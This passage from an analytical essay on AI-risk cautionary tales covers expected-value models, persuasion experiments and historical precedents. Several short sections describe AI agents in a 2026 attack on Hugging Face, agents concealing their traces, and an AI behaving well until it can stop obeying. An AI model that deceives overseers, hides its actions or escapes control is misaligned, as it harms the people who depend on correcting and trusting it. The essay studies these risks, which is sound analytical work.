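| 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.02 points | 500*v* | 0.1*v* |

Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only *v*, the value of one century. Under other assumptions, a more pessimistic estimate of the risk makes reducing it less valuable. If a measure removes one percentage point of risk instead of a fixed fraction, the gain is 0.01*v*/*r*, which is 0.5*v* when the risk is 2% and 0.05*v* when it is 20%. If each century is better than the last, with values of *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on, removing a fraction *f* of the risk gains *fv*/*r*.

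The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Suppose someone cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. Using invented figures for what happens later, the gain is as follows.

| Risk in later centuries | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 0.1*v* |
| Falls to 1% | 2*v* |
| Stays at 20% for four more centuries, then falls to 0.01% | about 82*v* |
| Falls to 0.01% straight away | 200*v* |

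So prevention is enormously valuable almost entirely because of the safe age that follows. If risk fell to 1% a century, which would already be a remarkable achievement, prevention would have only a hundredth of the value it would have if risk fell to 0.01%. Sagan's story therefore depends more on the safe age than on the peril before it, and Thorstad thinks the reasons people give for expecting that safety are weak.

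### Will the danger pass?

One reply is that the algebra is correct but the risk need not be constant. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the risk had been even 1% in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about one in 12 trillion. Anyone who thinks the risk is high now must therefore think that it has risen, which means it could change again. This is a fair objection to treating *r* as constant, but it gives no reason to expect *r* to fall, since a risk that rose because of new technology could stay high for as long as technology keeps advancing.

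Some defenders of the time of perils, including Sagan and Ord, hope that humanity will grow wiser and build institutions to match its power. This has happened to a degree, as with the treaties after Chernobyl, but wisdom would have to catch up with technology and then keep up for thousands of centuries. Others look to settlements on other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. Independent settlements are unlikely to exist soon, and although they would help against an asteroid, they would help much less against a hostile AI system, which could travel wherever people do.

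Others expect AI itself to end the danger. A highly capable system that reliably served human interests could detect engineered diseases, keep the peace and prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival. If that is possible, this century might be the one that decides humanity's future. But the argument depends on AI being both the largest threat and the permanent solution, and the system would have to remain in charge and benevolent for an extremely long time. People who doubt that anyone can control such a system have little reason to expect lasting safety from it.

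Ord is right that the perilous period cannot last, but it could end in extinction rather than in lower risk. The risk must fall if humanity is to survive for a million years, but that does not show that it is likely to fall.

A subtler reply is that nobody needs to be confident that the danger will pass. In the last row of the table, the gain is 200*v*. For someone who gives that future only a 1% chance, the expected gain from it is 2*v*, twenty times what the cut is worth if the danger never passes. The two values are equal when the chance is one in 2,000. Thorstad can answer that the chance may be lower still, because the hypothesis is very specific: a risk that has recently climbed must soon drop to almost nothing and stay there indefinitely. If the chance is one in a million, the safe future adds only 0.0002*v*. The dispute is therefore about how to assign a probability to something with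 no precedent, and neither side has a good method for that. One in a million looks overconfident, given how little anyone knows about the next thousand years. But the expected gain still depends on a guessed probability, and people who rest their case on it should say so.

The case for protecting people alive now doesn't depend on such a guess, and Thorstad's model doesn't weaken it. If the risk this century were 20%, cutting it to 18% would save 160 million of today's eight billion people in expectation, whatever happens to their distant descendants.

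## What the stories do to those who hear them

People found Diamond's account of Easter Island convincing long before anyone could test it against the islanders' genomes, so a story can evidently change minds whether or not its history is accurate. To measure this effect, researchers randomly assign people to different messages and compare their answers. The most relevant experiments tested either historical comparisons or warnings about AI, not both together, so their results apply only partly to stories like those of Szilard and Petrov.

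### Resemblances that should not matter

In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 42 political science undergraduates how to resolve an invented international crisis. He included small resemblances to the Second World War or Vietnam in the description. These resemblances were irrelevant to what a government should do, but they changed what the students recommended.

Despite their professional experience, the 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches in two companion experiments rated invented players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

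Even if the 42 students were split into only two groups, each group had just 21 members, and in groups that small only a large difference can be distinguished from chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that irrelevant resemblances can sway a judgement than of how much they sway it.

A historical comparison can influence how people think about AI even when nobody argues for it. A politician who calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI" may mean only a large programme with government money, but the phrase also suggests secrecy, a wartime enemy and a weapon at the end. When someone openly compares AI with 1914, listeners can at least object that AI companies have nothing like the railway timetables that governed mobilisation. Objecting may not help much, since Khong found that officials in 1965 kept their favourite analogies after colleagues had pointed out the flaws.

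### A president cites Munich

Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, tested explicit historical comparisons in three experiments with 4,444 American adults. Participants read about an invented crisis in 2030, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and about the president's response. In some versions, the president justified the response with a historical analogy, which for Taiwan was the Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia and failed to satisfy him. Participants then rated whether the president had chosen the best strategy. On average, an analogy raised the share who thought so by 7.4 percentage points, and the effect generally held among Democrats and Republicans.

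The comparison favors the analogy, because in the control version the president gave no reason at all. In the third experiment, some participants instead read that he had reached the same conclusion about China from his gut feeling, and others that he had relied on government experts. The Munich analogy was more persuasive than gut feeling but not detectably more persuasive than the experts. History may therefore persuade people mainly because it gives them a reason, in which case a campaigner who gave the underlying argument without the story might lose very little. This is tentative, since only the Munich analogy was compared with other reasons.

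Blair and colleagues also expected stories of failure to be more persuasive than stories of success. They wrote two versions of an analogy with the Bosnian War, one about the lives lost because America acted late and one about the lives it saved by acting. They found no evidence that the version about lives lost was more persuasive. People who warn about AI nearly always choose failures, but this result is no evidence that they need to.

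Analogies with the Vietnam War and the Philippine–American War had no statistically significant effect. Blair and colleagues think this is probably because the president used them to explain why he would not try to overthrow Iran's government, which did not directly support the limited strike he had chosen. Many tales about AI also don't directly support a particular policy. Someone who accepts the story of Chernobyl as a reason to avoid reckless tests could still want to license AI companies, inspect them or close them down.

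The analogies had their largest effect on the president's reputation. Favourable ratings of qualities such as competence, intelligence and knowledge of history rose by 14.2 points, while the share who expected his policy to succeed rose by 7.8 points. This is partly unsurprising, because mentioning Munich shows some knowledge of history. Still, when the head of an AI company compares himself with Szilard, listeners might ask whether the comparison has improved their opinion of the argument or only of him.

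Someone campaigning about AI lacks a president's authority, and in public debate opponents answer with their own stories, so a historical tale used to warn about AI would probably have a smaller effect than these experiments found. But many people have no settled opinion about AI policy, which could make them easier to persuade.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics say that warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Some add that the distraction suits the companies responsible. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such warnings distract people, in three experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain.

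In each experiment, three groups of participants each saw five news headlines with short introductions, and a control group saw none. One group's headlines were about AI as an existential risk, another's about its immediate harms and the third's about its benefits. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

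The existential headlines modestly increased belief in existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, the same headlines should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. Compared with the control group, ratings of immediate harms changed as follows:

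| Rating of AI's immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the +0.18 in the table is statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from distraction. The −0.42 narrowly misses the threshold and is the only hint that the critics might be right, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

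This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss present harms. But part of the critics' complaint concerns limited resources such as newspaper space, research money and lawmakers' time. Participants can rate every danger highly because they don't have to decide which ones get a committee's limited time. Reading five headlines may also affect people less than years of steady coverage.

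Participants reasonably thought existential risks less likely than immediate harms, but they rated the impact of both about equally. This is puzzling, because extinction would seem to matter more than misinformation if it happened. Perhaps people gave lower ratings to outcomes they did not believe in, although they were asked to suppose that each outcome had occurred. A vivid history might make a difference, because an account of Hiroshima shows what a catastrophe is like in a way that a headline does not. But people might also find it easier to dismiss because it is not about AI. The experiments took place in the first half of 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face gave people a real incident to think about.

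### From fear to action

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Across attitudes, intentions and behaviour, people who received the frightening message differed from the comparison group by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (*d* = 0.29). The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. If results follow a bell curve, the average person who received the message ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

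The messages frightened people more than they changed them, raising fear by a *d* of 1.00 in the 71 samples where researchers measured it. When Tannenbaum and colleagues compared high with moderate levels of fear within the same studies, the more frightening messages did not bring more change. The difference was −0.05, although with only 21 samples the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.34 and 0.24. Campaigners therefore probably gain little by making a grim story more frightening.

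Messages had a larger effect when they included an efficacy statement, which states that people can do what the message recommends or that doing it will work. The average effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one. It was also 0.43 for messages that recommended a single act, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for those that recommended a lasting change of habit.

Most of these comparisons are between different studies, so something other than the efficacy statement might explain the gap. Studies that tested fear appeals both with and without an efficacy statement had conflicting results. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had an effect of 0.81 on intentions with the statement and no effect without it. In a much smaller experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, the frightening message had its largest effect, 1.42, without the statement. The average is a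 better guide than either experiment, but adding an efficacy statement may not help a particular message.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also separated severity, meaning how bad the harm would be, from susceptibility, meaning how likely it is to affect the listener. Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behaviour, while those that stressed both changed all three. This is a problem for cautionary tales, because stories about the atomic bomb and the fall of Tenochtitlan convey severity well but give a listener in 2026 very little information about their own risk.

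*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute in which some psychologists argue that frightening messages make people defensive and very rarely work. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, which is strong evidence against the claim that they are counterproductive. But many studies measure what people think or intend, which can differ from what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than those who saw one without the fear appeal.

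A larger obstacle to applying this research to AI is that 202 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples concerned health, where advice is often well tested and protects the person who follows it. Someone who stops smoking lowers their own risk of cancer, but writing to a legislator about AI barely changes the writer's own risk, and experts disagree about what the legislator should do.

Climate change is a closer match, because it too requires collective action. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging such action in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which covered 59,440 people in 63 countries and included a control group that read a passage of literature. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. Participants could also complete up to eight pages of tedious number-checking,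 and the researchers paid for a tree for each page.

Messages designed to arouse negative emotions increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other approach. Yet none of the 11 approaches led people to plant more trees than the control group did, and the negative messages appeared to reduce planting. The approaches that seemed to do harm also took the longest, so some participants may have run out of patience, though some negative effects remained after the team adjusted for time. Sharing takes only a click, and anyone who judged the messages by shares alone would have concluded that the negative ones worked best.

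In this experiment too, a message about the effectiveness of collective action raised support for climate policies among participants who already had a moderate to high belief in climate change. The gains were small. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation, the approach that raised policy support the most, added only 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that telling people their own carbon footprint, a method that environmental agencies widely promote, did not change their behaviour.

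These findings suggest that someone who tells a cautionary tale about AI should also tell listeners what they can do. For example, the story of Three Mile Island could continue with the creation of INPO and the fall in emergency shutdowns, to show that people can make a dangerous industry safer. No one should expect a large effect, though, and the advice has to be honest. A campaigner who promised that signing a petition would prevent extinction might get more signatures, but would have no evidence for the promise. Even when fear produces action, it may lead to bad policy.

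In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners to talk less about extinction. They argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. They recommend emphasising nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and say that message tests with 1,063 respondents support this. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they know the practical problem well but also have a strategy to promote. Their advice fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people already worry more about immediate harms. But a message that wins support for protecting jobs may not win support for preventing loss of control over AI, which requires different laws.

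### Arms races and atomic bombs

Many writers worry that calling AI development a race encourages people to race. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) repeats a claim from a 2017 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that the metaphor stresses speed and pushes safety and ethics into the background. Stone's own work catalogues 49 kinds of metaphor, drawn from a database of 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies. The catalogue can help researchers count how often people describe AI as a race, but it does not measure how the description affects an audience.

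An experiment could test the claim by giving all participants the same facts about AI and changing only the comparison. One group would read about an arms race with China, another about the invention of nuclear weapons, and a third would get no comparison. All three groups would then say how much they supported faster development, mandatory inspections or an international limit.

It is hard to predict how these stories will affect the people who hear them. The Cold War arms race led to thousands of warheads but also to treaties, and the atomic bomb can bring to mind either the Manhattan Project or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Blair and colleagues' results suggest that an analogy helps most when it directly supports a particular policy. If so, the word "race" may matter less than how the story ends. A story that ends with America winning would presumably increase support for speed, while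 one that ends with both sides accepting inspections would increase support for restraint.

### AI models trained on the stories

Warnings about AI also end up in the text that developers use to train it. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, and developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. If much of the writing about AI describes machines that deceive their makers, a model may learn that AIs behave this way and do the same when it takes on the role of an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

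In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about AI systems that behave badly or well. Models trained on more text about misbehaving AI gave more misaligned responses in tests, and those trained on more text about well-behaved AI gave fewer. Later training as an assistant weakened both effects but did not remove them.

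The models were small compared with frontier systems, and the researchers generated the additional text for the experiment, so ordinary books and articles could affect the largest systems quite differently. The experiment also tested stories about AI, not histories of war. An account of July 1914 contains no AI for a model to imitate, but a modern warning that moves from 1914 to a scheming machine does. The risk that a model might imitate that machine is a weak reason to stop publishing such warnings, because developers choose their training text and can remove some of it or add better examples.

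## Are the stories too pessimistic?

Cautionary tales about AI usually end in disaster or near-disaster. Critics object that the people who tell them seek out disasters, leave out dangers that people have overcome, and do harm by spreading fear. In 2026 the opposite complaint also appeared, that the favourite story, about nuclear weapons, is too hopeful.

### Looking for disasters

Someone who wants to warn about AI can search all of recorded history for a frightening precedent and will nearly always find one. They would probably find one even if AI were perfectly safe, so the precedent is almost no evidence of danger.

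Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. If *D* is the claim that AI is dangerous and *E* is the discovery of a grim precedent, then

*P*(*D* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *D*)*P*(*D*) / [*P*(*E* | *D*)*P*(*D*) + *P*(*E* | not *D*)*P*(not *D*)].

Suppose a listener starts with a 10% belief that AI is dangerous, and a campaigner could find a grim precedent with probability 0.99 if AI is dangerous and 0.95 if it is safe. After hearing the story, the listener's belief should rise to 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.855), or about 10.4%. Five such stories would raise it to only about 12% if each came from an independent search, and to less in practice, because campaigners read the same books and each other's work.

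The result would be different if, instead of the campaigner choosing freely, someone listed powerful technologies in advance and picked one at random. If AI is more likely to be dangerous in a world where such technologies often end badly, the pick might be a disaster 30% of the time if AI is dangerous and 10% if it is safe. Picking a disaster would then raise a 10% belief that AI is dangerous to 25%. But people who disagree about AI would also disagree about the list, since one side would want it to include nuclear weapons and nerve gas and the other would want electricity and vaccines.

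Optimists are selective about history too. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme. One guest was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks people overstate its dangers. He argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history. Both examples and exceptions are easy to find. One exception is the nuclear missile, since no country has a reliable defence against a large attack after more than six decades of trying.

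Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's views with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that controlling a superintelligent system forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. They found that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable. The two disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. More precedents on either side would do little to settle those questions.

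In *AI Risk Skepticism*, which surveys sceptical arguments in order to rebut them, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) warn that the past is an unreliable basis for reassurance about AI. If they are right, it is an equally unreliable basis for alarm, unless the alarm rests on more than a resemblance between past events and AI.

A pessimistic story can sometimes still be useful, because people can learn from it how a disaster happened as well as that it happened. After Chernobyl, engineers who had never imagined that a shutdown button could set off a power surge knew to look for that flaw in other reactors. Whether a reactor had the flaw did not depend on why anyone had told them about Chernobyl. Similarly, a company that reads how OpenAI's agents met in a shared software store can check whether its own agents have anywhere similar to meet.

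A story can suggest where to look for a weakness, but the evidence comes from the inspection, which can change a belief much more than the story did. If an inspector would have an 80% chance of finding the weakness where AI is dangerous and a 20% chance where it is safe, finding it would raise a 10% belief that AI is dangerous to about 31%.

This is a good defence of the stories, but it covers only mechanisms that someone can look for. Many people fear that an AI system will behave well until it is strong enough to stop obeying. Current tests may not detect such a plan, and a historical example of human treachery would not improve them.

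### Warnings that people heeded

The second complaint is that successes are missing from the record. When no disaster follows a warning, people may have removed a real danger, the danger may never have been serious, or everyone may have been lucky. These cases look the same from the outside, so telling them apart requires some evidence of what would have happened if people had ignored the warning.

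For the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, that evidence is very good. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break off their chlorine atoms. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, which they later tightened into a ban.

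The governments acted before scientists had confirmed that chlorine was causing the Antarctic loss. Later measurements showed that the warning was right, and acting on it prevented the disaster. The amount of chlorine in the stratosphere has fallen since the 1990s, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody had regulated CFCs, and found that it would have lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

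The year 2000 bug is harder to classify. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they would treat the year as 1900. A program that worked out a person's age by subtraction could get a negative number. The US government estimated that the United States alone spent about $100 billion finding and repairing such faults. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded that the experts had raised a false alarm.

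One way to test whether the Y2K repairs were necessary is to compare countries that prepared thoroughly with countries that did not. Italy and Russia did much less than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that Americans spent some of their money unnecessarily. But the less prepared countries often relied less on computers, and they benefited when foreign manufacturers repaired software that they also used. At a hospital in Sheffield, a computer that had not been fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. So the danger was real, and people mostly removed it, though probably at too high a price, but the predictions of general collapse were false alarms.

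The warning about recombinant DNA came from the scientists doing the work. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest such work. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most research could resume under precautions matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

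The American government issued rules in 1976 and then relaxed them as experiments turned up no special hazard. Laboratories have since done ordinary gene splicing routinely for decades without causing the epidemic that Berg's critics feared. The fear was largely a false alarm, but it was reasonable to raise it in 1974, when nobody knew that. The pause was short, and scientists learned during the cautious years that they could safely be less cautious. Asilomar isn't evidence that all biological research is safe, since some experiments now deliberately make dangerous viruses more dangerous.

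A small disaster can also serve as a warning. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the attack on Hugging Face with the Morris worm of November 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to measure the size of the internet by copying itself from machine to machine. A mistake in the code made it copy itself far too often, and it overwhelmed about 6,000 computers, or 10% of the network. That figure is doubtful, because Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, later recalled being there when someone guessed that the internet had 60,000 machines and that the worm had reached a tenth of them.

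Within weeks, the American government funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such attacks. Silicon Prairies concludes that people should welcome accidents of this kind because they let institutions prepare for malicious attackers. That is too optimistic, since people heeded the warning only in part. Much more destructive worms spread in the early 2000s through the same sort of careless programming.

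Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but there is no good way to test whether deterrence and treaties are the reason. Nobody can relax deterrence for a decade to see what happens, or compare our world with one that had no treaties.

Some predicted disasters didn't happen because the warning was a false alarm, and others because people heeded it. Only the false alarms are evidence that the next warning may be wrong too. The ozone layer was in as much danger as the chemists said, and people acted on the warning, which is a reason to take such warnings seriously and to be less fatalistic about what people can do. Critics are wrong to count all these cases as failed prophecies, and campaigners are wrong to leave them out, because mentioning only the disasters makes AI look harder to deal with than history suggests.

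The successes also had an advantage that AI may lack, because people could measure ozone, read the faulty code and test weakened bacteria before the worst had happened. Many people hope that AI systems will likewise fail in small ways before they fail in a fatal one, and that people will learn from the small failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how an advanced system will fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. The incidents of 2026 partly support the hope, because small failures did come first. It is less clear whether people will learn enough from them.

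### Nobody records an extinction

Pessimists have another answer to the list of successes. If a past danger had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it, so every history book comes from a world that survived, however narrowly. This extreme case of a selection effect is called observer selection.

Suppose one theory implies that humanity had a 90% chance of destroying itself by now, and another implies a 10% chance. Someone who finds the two equally plausible and treats survival as ordinary evidence would lower their belief in the more dangerous theory from 50% to 10%. But nobody would have been alive to observe humanity's destruction, and if that cancels the evidence, their belief should stay at 50%.

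People can only look back on disasters that they survived, but their survival may still be some evidence that the dangers were not so great. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they all missed. The prisoner could never have noticed being hit, yet he has an excellent reason to think that they missed on purpose. Philosophers still argue about which cases resemble the firing squad.

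Even if the pessimists are right about this, the argument applies only to events that would have left no one to write about them. A nuclear war in 1962 would have killed a huge number of people, but probably not everyone, and the survivors would certainly have recorded it. So the absence of a nuclear war is real evidence, though weak. The same goes for the ozone layer and the year 2000 bug.

Observer selection also doesn't hide smaller versions of a disaster. Geologists can estimate how often giant asteroids strike by counting the craters of smaller ones, on the Moon as well as on Earth. If powerful technologies often came close to ending civilisation, the record should contain many partial catastrophes, which people can count. Most importantly, observer selection is a reason to doubt that a long record of survival proves safety, but it is not evidence that any particular technology is dangerous.

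### What fear has cost

The third complaint is that frightening stories do damage even when the danger is real. The usual example is nuclear power. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, two climate scientists, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971, mainly because it replaced coal, whose smoke kills people every day without making the news. If so, people have also died because fear kept reactors from being built.

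Germany is the clearest case, because its government closed working reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures were causing about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from the power stations that replaced the reactors. At that rate, the closures would cause more than 4,000 deaths in four years, about as many as the lower estimates of eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl.

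Fear is harder to blame in the United States, where electricity companies were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, because construction costs had soared and demand was growing more slowly than expected. The story of nuclear power is also a cautionary tale, about too much caution, and critics of the other tales chose it because it supports their view. Someone could respond with the example of CFCs, where fear did a great deal of good.

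The comparison with AI is still fair in principle. If AI speeds up the discovery of medicines, a long delay will cause deaths, and nobody will be able to name the people who died. But economists could make the German estimate only because they knew what replaced the reactors and how harmful it was. No one can yet make a similar calculation for a delay in AI.

Some critics think that talk of extinction also makes AI more dangerous. A 2023 editorial in Nature argued that it encourages countries to race and investors to spend, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings caused this, and suggest that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Uuk works for the Future of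 Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but the explanation is still sensible. Experiments on readers also have not found that such warnings distract people from present harms.

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford centre for international security, warns that comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous habits of the arms race. If only total disaster matters, any measure against it looks justified and lesser harms look unimportant. The paper prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would dim the sun and ruin harvests around the world. It suggests that disinformation and distrust could spread through society in a similarly complicated way.

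This is a better guide to gradual harms, but it is hardly gentler, since famine after a nuclear war might kill more people than the bombs. It also fits some dangers poorly. An AI system taking control of a network would be a sudden event with an identifiable cause, and people have no good reason to keep only one picture of AI in mind.

### Normal technology after the summer of 2026

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, offer the most developed alternative to the frightening stories. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this does not require drastic policies. They call AI "normal" because they think people can deal with it much as they have dealt with other powerful inventions,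 rather than as something like a new species. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

The attack on Hugging Face was an awkward test for this view. Its defenders Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, in which they concede several mistakes. They had concentrated on the effects of widespread AI use and paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so how quickly it could become good at a skill like hacking while remaining poor at other things.

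The second concession matters most. A technology is normal in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense only if the people in charge of it behave with a normal degree of responsibility, and the leading company did not. They say that known control methods would have prevented the attack. They now want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, and they call for more research on controlling agents and for standards on how companies govern themselves. They describe themselves as cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI's abilities if companies invest enough in it.

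They also think much of their view has survived. They had predicted that AI would advance continuously and that problems would show up while still small. They think this happened, since the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and the public found out and reacted fiercely.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, sees the same facts very differently. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes her as writing that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worries that nobody will get such a clear warning again, because later groups of agents will hide their traces better and companies might play down the problem.

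The incidents cannot settle this argument, because investigators can only count the agents they catch, and most of those would be clumsy even if skilful ones existed too. A trend over time would be better evidence. Cotra's reading would look much stronger if outside investigators found that agents hid their actions better with each new model and companies took longer to notice. If companies instead caught them sooner and sooner, Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably claim success. Cotra's percentage describes how the event felt to a well-informed person and is not a measurement.

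### A 1% chance

People who defend frightening stories can admit nearly everything above and still say that it is worse to ignore a real danger, and perhaps lose everything, than to waste money on precautions against an imaginary one. Like Russell's argument from the stakes, this argument rests on the expected loss. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, a measure certain to prevent it is worth paying for when the loss would be more than 100 times the measure's cost.

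People think about insurance this way, and it is a good answer to anyone who says that an unlikely danger is not worth preparing for. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting for certainty about AI with buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. But insurers know roughly how many houses burn down each year. The 1% for AI is not based on any such count, so a person who wants a different answer can choose a different number.

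A 1% chance of ending civilisation is a larger risk to assign to an unknown danger than it may seem. If fifty inventions had each carried that risk, the chance of surviving all fifty would have been 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%. Anyone who assigns a 1% risk to every alarming technology, including recombinant DNA, is therefore making a strong claim about how lucky humanity has already been.

How much harm an invented figure does depends on the cost of the precaution. If a human life is valued, as a rough illustration, at $1 million, the death of all eight billion people is a loss of $8,000 trillion. The table compares a $10 billion safety programme with a long halt to AI development costing $10 trillion, on the generous assumption that either would remove the danger completely.

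| Chance of extinction | Expected loss prevented | Safety programme ($10 billion) | Long halt ($10 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $80 trillion | Pays | Pays |
| 0.01% | $800 billion | Pays | Does not pay |
| 0.0001% | $8 billion | Narrowly fails | Does not pay |

The cheap programme is worth having over a huge range of guesses, so it hardly matters that the 1% is invented. The decision on a halt does depend on the figure, because it changes somewhere between 1% and 0.01%, and we can't learn from historical stories which is closer to the truth. Counting future generations would make the loss far larger, though by Thorstad's reasoning only if later centuries are safe. A halt might also add dangers, for example by leaving the field to a country that ignored it, and the calculation would then depend on two invented probabilities.

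None of this justifies ignoring a danger because it is hard to estimate. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, objects to their classing some risks as "speculative" and giving them low priority. The objection is fair, since a risk is neither smaller nor larger because nobody can measure it. When a probability is very uncertain, the sensible response is to begin with measures that would be worth taking even if it turned out to be small. Much of what Kapoor and Narayanan now recommend is of this kind, and they say they share common ground on such policies with the people who fear extinction.

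### Is the nuclear story too hopeful?

The September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs that found no equivalent of Hiroshima in AI also argues that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons overrate the system for controlling those weapons, according to Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian translation on an Azerbaijani news site. People who make the comparison often regard that system as a success. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there would be between 15 and 25 nuclear powers within ten years, yet today there are nine, and 81 years have passed without a nuclear war. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls nuclear weapons the exception among the inventions of their time, nearly all of which spread around the world.

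The essay gives treaties and inspectors much less of the credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their early programmes under heavy American pressure. Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's and Syria's. Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb would cost too much, and Argentina and Brazil lost interest after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb because they wanted it badly enough and could withstand the pressure.

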